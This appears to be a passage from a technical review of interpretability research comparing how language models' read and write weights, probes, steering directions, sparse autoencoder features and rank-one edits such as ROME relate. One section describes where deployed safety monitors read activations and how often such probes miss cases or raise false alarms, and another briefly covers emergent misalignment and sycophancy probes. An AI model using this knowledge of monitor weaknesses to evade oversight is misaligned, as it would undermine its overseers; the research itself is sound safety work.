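The alignment between write weights and unembedding therefore forms within the first 1% of training, while the unembedding is changing fastest. The score falls later, but this could happen without training removing the alignment. Suppose the changes after step 1,000 had four times the squared size of the weights at that point and were random relative to the prediction subspace. The score would then fall to (2.52 + 4 × 1) / 5, or 1.30, with the original alignment intact. Ruscio and Thompson interpret the decline roughly this way, as later changes landing outside the subspace.

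They also describe the prediction subspace as stable after step 1,000. The last column is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because it compares every checkpoint with the start of training. Its values would also stay at about 0.14 if the subspace kept turning after step 1,000.

Ruscio and Thompson report that error signals point into the prediction subspace only early in pretraining. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, perhaps one in 50,000, although a word such as "the" may make up 5% of the text. For the first few hundred steps, much of the error is therefore the same in every text, because common tokens need higher scores. Once the model has learned how common each token is, this shared part averages out, and the remaining errors differ from text to text. This probably explains at least some of the timing, since Cancedda found that the strongest unembedding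 direction in LLaMA 2 mostly reflects token frequency.

In the first version's estimate, if each error signal consisted only of the correct token's unembedding vector, 13–29% of it would lie in the prediction subspace, or about 7 to 24 times chance. Actual alignment updates to write weights score 1.10, so the incorrect tokens' contributions, the differences between texts and the passage through other layers evidently remove nearly all of this concentration.

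Independent work supports the idea of an early upheaval, but not the specific result about write weights. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked how many dimensions the representations effectively use during pretraining, in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. In both families, the representations first collapse into few dimensions, then expand into many, and later become more concentrated again. They measured activations, which feed into the read updates. Nobody seems to have measured the write-weight trajectory outside Pythia.

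### Other measurements of post-training updates

Other researchers have compared weights before and after the later stages of training, but with different reference directions. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studied 12 training sequences in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and described each update in terms of the original matrix's singular pairs. An update can change a pair's strength. It can also connect existing directions in a new way, so that the matrix responds to r₁ by writing some of w₂. In matrices that aren't square, it can also involve directions the matrix didn't use before.

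Training hardly changed the strengths. The cosine similarity between the lists of strengths before and after was above 0.9999 in every case. Qi and colleagues then undid only the changes in strength and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. For 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved the average score by at least one point, this moved the average score by no more than 4.3 points. The exception, a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often got stuck in long loops of reconsidering its answer.

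The 24-out-of-25 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of these models the changes in strength were such a small part of the update that removing a random part of equal size also made little difference. But if new connections account for most of the improvement, a matrix can acquire new behaviour while its strongest read and write directions, and their token lists, stay nearly the same.

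Qi and colleagues found no clear division between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, which agrees with the revised claim that the training objective matters less than it first seemed. They didn't compare changes in read weights with changes in write weights, but named this as a question for future work.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers avoids the principal directions of the pretrained weights, whereas supervised tuning targets them. This doesn't directly contradict Ruscio and Thompson, because the reference directions differ. A direction along which the stream varies a lot may have little effect on a particular matrix's output, so an update can favor the stream's main directions while avoiding the matrix's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that "any objective" includes reinforcement learning without testing it.

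*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much training changed each singular direction on the input and output sides of the attention output matrix in a model's first block, then subtracts one from the other. The difference is almost zero everywhere. Only the output side of this matrix is in the residual stream, since its input comes from inside the head, so the comparison doesn't show whether training changes reading and writing equally. The match is also partly expected, because the singular directions that rotate most are those with nearly equal singular values, and their input and output sides rotate together. The result is therefore compatible with training changing query and output matrices differently.

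The choice of reference directions matters on the write side too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that had learned to give bad advice on one topic, such as medicine or finance, and then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics too. Nadaf built a small write subspace from the updates these models had in common. Fine-tuning updates fell into it about a hundred times more than chance would predict, though part of this result is circular because such updates also defined the subspace. Even so, a score near 1 in the prediction subspace means only that an update doesn't favor those 50 directions, and the update may well be concentrated in others.

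### From directions to words

None of these scores measures decodability. The main input directions are the ones along which the stream varies most, and Ruscio and Thompson didn't try to name them. These directions could reflect a token's position or frequency as easily as its subject. The prediction subspace is more closely connected to words, but a write update could point along the unembedding vector of "Paris" and still lie mostly outside that subspace. Alignment updates also change weights that already hold content from pretraining, so an update's direction is weak evidence of how readable the complete weight is.

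The timing result has a similar limit. A group of write weights can align with the unembedding's strongest directions without any single write direction having a clear theme. Write weights that align with the unembedding early in pretraining should still be easier to translate through it, which would give vocabulary projection an advantage on the write side. The edits and restricted training runs in the same study test what the weights can do, which is yet another property.

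*Backward Lens* comes closest to testing whether weight updates decode to words. Katz and colleagues projected the vectors that make up an MLP's gradient onto the vocabulary, using the stream vectors a for the input weights and the error signals δ for the output weights. In their main illustration, they trained a model to answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". The update to the input weights decodes to "team", a word related to what the MLP was reading. The update to the output weights moves them towards "Paris".

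In a training update, the "imprint" leaves a copy of the current input on the read vectors, so that the same neurons will respond more or less strongly next time, and the "shift" moves the write vectors towards the desired answer. The desired token has a negative coefficient in the error signal, so it tends to appear at the bottom of the token list, where someone who looked only at the top would miss it.

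The unembedding matrix can therefore decode both kinds of update into words, at least for a single prompt. Updates to read weights are made of residual stream vectors, so decoding them shows only that the stream is decodable at that layer. Decoding updates to write weights depends on the error signal starting from the unembedding.

That dependence supports the suspicion that Dar and colleagues' 12 to 0 result on film reviews came from the new classifier rather than from a general advantage for read weights. Katz and colleagues kept the model's own unembedding and found the write updates readable. But the two studies differ in other ways, and a single edit is much simpler than the accumulated result of training on many texts.

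## Detecting a concept and producing it: probes and sparse autoencoder features

A read direction has to separate cases where a concept is present from cases where it isn't, while a write direction has to add the concept in a form that later components can use. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore be a poor choice for writing it. Researchers can study this difference without changing the model's weights, because a probe reads from the residual stream much as a component does, and steering writes to it.

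### Filters and patterns

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and carries a concept s and an unrelated distractor n:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The concept lies along (1, 0), since raising s by 1 raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged. But (1, 0) is a poor detector, because x₁ also varies with the distractor. The best detector is (1, −1), which subtracts the distractor and recovers s exactly. Its cosine with the concept's direction is only 0.71.

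The detector is also a poor direction to add to the stream. Adding (1, −1) raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which is the same as raising the concept by 2 and lowering the distractor by 1. Adding (1, 0) changes only the concept.

In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Stefan Haufe and colleagues called the detecting direction a filter and the direction along which the concept appears a pattern. The pattern a follows from the filter w:

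a = Σw / (variance of w · x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw is (1, 0). The variance of the detector's output is 1, and the formula gives back the concept's direction. Brain researchers use this conversion because a decoder can give weight to a place with no relevant signal merely to cancel noise, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains.

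A filter's token list can mislead for the same reason. In the example, an unrelated token whose unembedding vector is (0, −1) scores 1 on the filter, as high as a token that matches the concept exactly. It scores 0 on the pattern. Franco and colleagues' formula for the ideal query direction of an attention head tilts away from distractors in the same way. If a model's read weights generally behave like filters and its write weights like patterns, vocabulary projection will tend to favor the write side even with a perfect dictionary.

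### Where detection and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this split in three language models. They started from the mean difference Δμ, the average stream vector for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it, which is a common choice for steering. They then adjusted it for how much the vectors vary within each group:

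w is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the within-group covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels distractors, like (1, −1) in the example, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In theory, Haufe's formula turns the ideal detector into the mean difference, so increasing λ moves the direction from a filter to its pattern.

Sadeghi and Becker studied the concepts of truthfulness and positive sentiment in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They read and steered the stream a little before the middle layer. To compare the directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that all disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. In the table, detection is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

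| Measure | Best detector | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, both concepts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect on truthfulness | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
| Steering effect on sentiment | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths. How much the two directions differ depends on the concept. The best detector steers weakly for truthfulness, but about as well as the mean difference for sentiment. Directions between the detector and the mean difference steered sentiment 27–56% better, but that gain shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used the same texts.

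The result shows that real residual streams have enough correlated variation for the difference between filters and patterns to matter. It doesn't show what the models' own read and write weights contain, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted all these directions to labelled examples.

The two directions can also be much further apart than in the small example. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separates real from invented things with a perfect detection score of 1.000. The direction that makes the model refuse to answer about invented things scores only about 0.7 as a detector. According to the paper, the cosine between the detection and control directions is 0.12–0.20 across four models, but it doesn't predict how easily one can steer a behaviour.

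Detectors also seem to transfer between models better than steering directions do. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the three models' streams on neutral text. A detector moved to another model kept 81–91% of the above-chance detection of that model's own detector. A mean difference moved the same way kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because detection scores near the maximum can't differ much. On a scale without that ceiling, the detector did better in 9 of 12 cases.

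### Features with an encoder and a decoder

Sparse autoencoders give each concept a read direction and a write direction of its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, usually with far more features than the stream has dimensions. For a stream vector x, it computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder W_enc reads the stream and gives each feature an activation, and the function σ sets most activations to zero. The decoder W_dec rebuilds the stream vector by adding one direction per active feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, which tends to produce features that people can name.

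A sparse autoencoder feature resembles an ungated MLP neuron, with one vector for reading and one for writing. But the autoencoder isn't part of the model, and its decoder learns to reproduce the stream's contents, not to change the model's output. In Haufe's terms, the encoder vectors act as filters and the decoder vectors as patterns. This training doesn't guarantee that adding a decoder vector will have the effect its token list suggests.

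Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, which tests only the reading half. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with two methods based on the writing half. One projects the feature's write vector onto the vocabulary. The other amplifies the feature while the model runs on random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a short description.

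They gave every description two tests. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the model under study wrote text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing right.

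The study covered autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and the two output-based methods did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30 points. Combining the evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Each kind of description captures something the other misses, so neither alone is a good basis for saying that a feature has no meaning.

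Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 Gemma features, comparing those based on activating texts with those based on vocabulary projection. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the description from vocabulary projection was broader, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For the other 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. These percentages cover only descriptions that had passed both tests, so they can't show how often a feature is readable on one side alone.

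The write vector can also help identify what a feature reads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that a public database listed as "dead" because no text in its collection activated them. They then built prompts from the tokens that the output-based methods had found. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token. The researchers made up to 1,600 attempts per feature, so some of the successes may have had little to do with the token lists.

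### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) asked which features are useful for steering. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens with the highest logits when its decoder vector is projected through the unembedding matrix.

The input score measures whether the feature responds to these tokens. Arad and colleagues collected up to 100 sentences that activate the feature and took the token in each that activates it most. The score is the share of those tokens that are on the list.

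The output score measures whether the feature makes the model produce them. They amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model now ranked highest. From its rank r, its probability p and the vocabulary size V, they calculated

(1 − r/V) p

and subtracted the value without amplification.

A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma-2 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it a little has no effect, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

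Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, output scores were high and input scores were near zero. In the layers between, both were low. Few features scored high on both, though the study shows this only in a plot and gives no percentage. One such feature, for "contact", made the model write "lenses", which suggests that these features also tend to continue a phrase.

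The input score measures whether a feature promotes the same words it responds to, so a low score doesn't mean that the feature's encoder is hard to interpret. A feature that responds to "Ireland" and promotes "Dublin" would score zero if "Ireland" were missing from its token list, even though its encoder and decoder are both easy to interpret. The high scores in early layers also depend on the model. Gemma ties its embedding and unembedding, so its token lists can include the current word, which is mostly what the residual stream contains in early layers.

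Selecting features by output score makes steering much more effective. Without selection, the model's continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 words from the feature's list. Using only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4. Using only late-layer features gave about 0.8, so the score helps beyond selecting for depth. But this test is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

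AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, is more independent. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it over scores that other researchers had published. The gains over their own run without feature selection were smaller, with the average rising from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These gains are hard to interpret because AxBench assigns each concept a feature, so removing the weak features also removes their concepts from the average. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

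*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the main point with other steering methods and tasks. It found that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour was not the best way to steer towards it. Features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about as well as the best-correlated features, so evidence from the read side still has some use in choosing what to write.

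### The dispute over patched directions

An effect on the output isn't always good evidence either. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt and replace part of its internal state with the state from another prompt. To patch only a direction v of length 1, they change the state h to

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ is the state from the other prompt. The formula uses v to read the difference between the two prompts and then uses it again to write that difference. A direction made of two unrelated halves, one that detects the difference and one that affects the output, can therefore pass the test.

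*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that copies its input. An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two coordinate axes, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output is now what an input of 5 would give, even though the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the signal.

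Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task about Mary, John and the drink. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a position signal that determines which name later heads copy. The researchers trained one direction among the layer 8 MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after that layer, so that patching either would make the model predict the wrong name. In the table, a shift of 100% means that the model on average favors neither name.

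| Patched part | Shift towards the wrong name | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part the later heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive | 111.5% | 45.1% |

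The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't influence the output is removed. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the patch had activated a normally inactive pathway. The stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part is removed. Its cosine similarity with the direction the later heads are most sensitive to is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is one of the few direct measurements of how closely a signal in the stream aligns with what later components read. The match is close but not exact, as expected of a pattern and its filter, and patching along either direction works.

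Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the training method that found these directions, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that real signals often lie partly in directions that the next weights map to zero, so a genuine direction can also fail a test that removes that part. In the tiny network, they calculated that the third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the signal, keeps only 20% of its effect under this test.

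That calculation holds only if the remaining vector keeps its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the remaining vector gives an output of 5 again, so the genuine direction passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because the output in this network depends on only one direction of the hidden state, and removing the part that doesn't affect the output always leaves that direction. We therefore can't use this tiny network to tell whether the test works.

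The reply is stronger on the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. In their own run, the stream direction changed it 70% of the time. They also point out that the percentage shift can be large when little has changed. If a patch reduces the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component needn't change the answer.

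Both sides found a direction in the stream that works, and later researchers have followed the advice to patch there, for example in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025). But the same problem can arise in the stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied why a trained direction often changes the output more than the whole state that contains it, as the stream direction in the table does. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

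In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a trained direction in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole final state did. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it selects such directions. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the full change in input, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction carries a concept unless one also knows the effect of replacing the whole state.

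### Where to attach a probe

A monitor is a probe that runs while people use the model, and its developers have to choose where in the model it reads. Several studies have compared reading from the residual stream with reading from the output of a single component. None of the comparisons below tests the model's own read weights, so they show only where a newly trained probe can find information.

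Whether probes work better on attention outputs or on the residual stream depends on the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that probes for harmful content did slightly better on attention outputs than on the stream (0.90 against 0.89 accuracy), with a larger gap on unfamiliar data (0.65 against 0.60). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found the opposite for word identity. In the middle layers, probes scored about 0.6–0.9 on the stream and about 0.2–0.4 on attention outputs. Probes for inflection, such as tense, worked well on both, but still did better on the stream.

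These findings are compatible. A word's identity is in the stream from the start, so attention doesn't have to write it again at the same position. Whether a request is harmful often depends on several words, which attention can combine. A probe on attention outputs can then detect the result with less unrelated content around it.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on attention head outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. The signal was strongest in the middle layers at all three sites, and among the attention heads it was concentrated in a few.

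The type of probe can matter more than where it reads from. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two probes of DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions, each at its best layer (layer 32 for both). A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, while a probe that learned which tokens to attend to reached 87.98%. Trained on random labels, the attention probe reached only 28.24%, so it was reading information from the activations rather than learning the task by itself.

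AI companies have also described where their own monitors read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the residual stream at one fixed layer in the middle of the model and combine the scores from all tokens. This work informed the monitors Google has since deployed in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes linear probes that read a single layer and others that join the activations of several layers into one vector.

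Both companies trained their probe directions for separation, which is what a monitor needs, rather than choosing them by looking at token lists. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the mean difference was usually the better direction for steering, but it detected concepts with a score of only 0.60–0.89. If a direction's readings on texts with and without a concept follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a detection score of 0.97 that misses 9% of cases also raises a false alarm on 9% of the other texts. With a score of 0.75, both rates are 32%. A direction with a clear token list could be at either level, because the list doesn't show how much the direction's readings vary for other reasons.

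There is still reason to monitor directions that demonstrably affect the output. A probe may rely on something that merely accompanied the concept in its training examples, and it can fail when that changes. Wu and colleagues note that activations can correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on predictions. It seems reasonable to expect that a direction the model uses would be less vulnerable to such changes and give better evidence of what the model will do, but none of these studies tests whether such directions work better on new kinds of text.

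The importance of the causal evidence depends on the monitor's purpose. Google's probes are meant to detect harmful requests, and a request is harmful whether or not the model would comply, so a good detector is enough. A direction that influences the model's behaviour is more useful in a monitor meant to predict that behaviour. For some concepts, the best detector may also steer the model well, as it did for sentiment.

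Sadeghi and Becker also used each direction for the task it does best. A probe flagged questions that the model was unlikely to answer correctly, and they steered the three models towards saying "I don't know" only on those questions. Steering on every question made Llama abstain on an extra 7% of the questions it would have answered correctly. Using the probe first reduced this to 2% and kept 65% of the useful abstentions, meaning those added on uncertain wrong answers. In Qwen, the loss of correct answers fell from 3% to 0.8%, and 84% of the useful abstentions remained. In Gemma, the loss was already below 1%, and the probe made little difference. A simpler check, based on how uncertain the model was about its first word, worked better than the probe in Llama but not in the other two models.

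## Editing read weights and write weights

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding a direction to the activations. To change a model permanently, researchers edit its weights. The simplest such edit adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one write vector w and one read vector r:

new W = W + w rᵀ

For an input x, the edited matrix outputs its original result plus (r · x) w. The read half, r, therefore controls when and how strongly the edit acts, and the write half, w, is the direction it adds. As with singular pairs, usually only one half of a rank-one edit lies in the residual stream. That half is w if the matrix writes to the stream and r if it reads from it.

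### Removing a word, a subject or a single fact

Some rank-one edits remove a direction u (of length 1) from one side of a matrix W. Subtracting u uᵀW removes everything W writes along u. Subtracting W u uᵀ makes W's output independent of the input's component along u.

Suppose a head's OV matrix contains three associations. The head reads "France" and writes "Paris", reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Paris", and reads "France" and writes "French". If the directions for these words are all perpendicular, the possible edits have the following effects.

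| Edit | France → Paris | Eiffel Tower → Paris | France → French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the write direction "Paris" | removed | removed | kept |
| Remove the read direction "France" | removed | kept | removed |
| Remove only the product of the two | removed | kept | kept |

Removing one of a head's write directions suppresses a word regardless of the input, while removing one of its read directions stops the head from responding to a subject. Changing one fact and nothing else therefore requires choosing both a read direction and a write direction.

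### How ROME chose the two halves

The best-known method of this kind is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Later methods, such as MEMIT, spread the edit over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, but they build on the same idea. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME edits the output matrix W of one MLP in three steps:

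1. It finds a key k, the average activations of the MLP's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle". The average is over 50 short random texts that end in the name.
2. It finds a value v, the MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent searches for this vector, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that the key now produces the value.

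The update in step 3 is

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

with

Λ = (v − Wk) / (C⁻¹k · k)

Here Λ is the write half and C⁻¹k is the read half. The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, on Wikipedia text.

Suppose there are only two neurons, the key is (1, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first neuron's average squared activation is four times the second's. The read half C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with the key is 1.25. ROME therefore changes the first neuron's output vector by 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the required change v − Wk, and the second neuron's by 80%. Both neurons have an activation of 1 for the Space Needle, so the two parts add up to the full change.

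The busier neuron gets the smaller change because it is active on more unrelated text. An even split would insert the same fact, but the average squared disturbance to other text would be 1.25 (4 × 0.5² + 0.5²), compared with 0.8 (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) for ROME's split. The read half is thus a filter as described in the previous section, and the formula has the same form as Franco and colleagues' ideal query direction. The filter is imperfect, because a different subject that activated only the second neuron, with a key of (0, 1), would still receive 80% of the change.

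On a standard set of questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited question alone doesn't show that the method reflects how the model stores facts, or that either half is decodable. The read half is a pattern over neurons, which the unembedding can't translate into tokens. ROME finds the write half by searching for a vector that produces the new answer, whether or not a person could name what that vector represents.

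Every row of the matrix an edit adds is a multiple of the same read vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify which layer someone has edited.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so they edited a middle-layer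 MLP.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

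These percentages exaggerate the case somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across them all, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is the same situation that tracing creates.

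Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the residual stream well, since the stream is a sum, so a large enough vector from one MLP can outweigh several others. Causal tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, but editing requires knowing where a new vector would change the answer. Tracing was still useful for finding the right token and choosing MLPs over attention.

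A later experiment found much the same for attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, selected the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, whose outputs best let a probe distinguish true answers from false ones. Steering at these heads made the model more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they instead trained rank-one edits to the attention output weights, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an edit that could use every head. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probe.

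Heads that were good for reading truthfulness were therefore not especially good for writing it. What the result implies for the edits' own read halves is less clear, because Wang and Veitch restricted only the write half to the chosen heads. The read half could use the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer, so an edit that wrote through a random head could still have used a more informative head to set its strength.

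### The question in 2026

Work from 2026 mostly supports Hase and colleagues on the choice of an exact layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt, so tracing did not identify a single layer to edit for that fact.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing one fixed layer per model with editing the best layer for each fact, found by trying every layer. The fixed layer usually did almost as well. The largest gaps, shown here as the accuracy of the edited answers, were on a set of biographical texts.

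| Model | Best layer for each text | One fixed layer | Layer from causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

They chose these fixed layers using the test texts, which gives the fixed layers an advantage over the traced ones. However, layers chosen on separate data also worked well, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Datta and colleagues also show how to estimate a good layer from gradients without making any edits.

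Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a looser connection between tracing and editing in models that fill in masked text. Both favored early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, as in ordinary models, but the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers and did not match them exactly. Park and Jo therefore selected layers by measuring edits directly.

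Some results are more favorable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. This contradicts the 2023 result less directly than it seems to, because it compares a few layers and positions overall, not individual facts. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested an image-capable version of Gemma3, comparing traced layers with the last three layers and with layers chosen separately for each input. The traced layers beat the last three on four of five measures, but mostly by less than half a point. Choosing layers for each input gave the most reliable edits (96.0% against 95.2% for tracing) but slightly worse results on rephrased questions.

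Causal tracing also remains in use. The editing method *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose layers in six models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to edit general rules, such as formulas, in early layers and specific instances in middle layers. Tracing seems reasonable for finding a broad region, but trial edits are a better guide to the exact layer.

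The dispute has lasted partly because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem because it fixes in advance which parameters will store the information, so later methods have a known target. The same approach could help compare read and write weights by storing some facts in each. The editing studies so far can't make that comparison because they all edit write weights. ROME and MEMIT change MLP output matrices, and Wang and Veitch changed attention output matrices.

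### Edits built from the unembedding

The write half of an edit doesn't have to come from a search. Ruscio and Thompson built one from the unembedding alone. They took the unembedding vectors of a set of words, such as capital cities, scaled each to length 1, and combined them in a weighted average with direction u. They then applied

new W = W − 0.5 u uᵀW

to the attention output and MLP output matrices in every layer. This halves whatever those matrices write along u. The edit's read half is Wᵀu, which responds whenever the matrix would have written along u, so the method needs no examples of when to act.

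They tested it on Wikipedia sentences that should continue with a capital city, a continent or a chemical element. The table shows the average fall in the log-probability of the right word, in nats. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 3 nats by about 20.

| Model | Training | Fall (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | base | 3.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | base | 3.43 |
| Six aligned Llama, Tulu and Qwen models | supervised or preference tuning | 1.94–2.81 |
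| Mistral-7B | supervised tuning | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | preference tuning | 0.03 |

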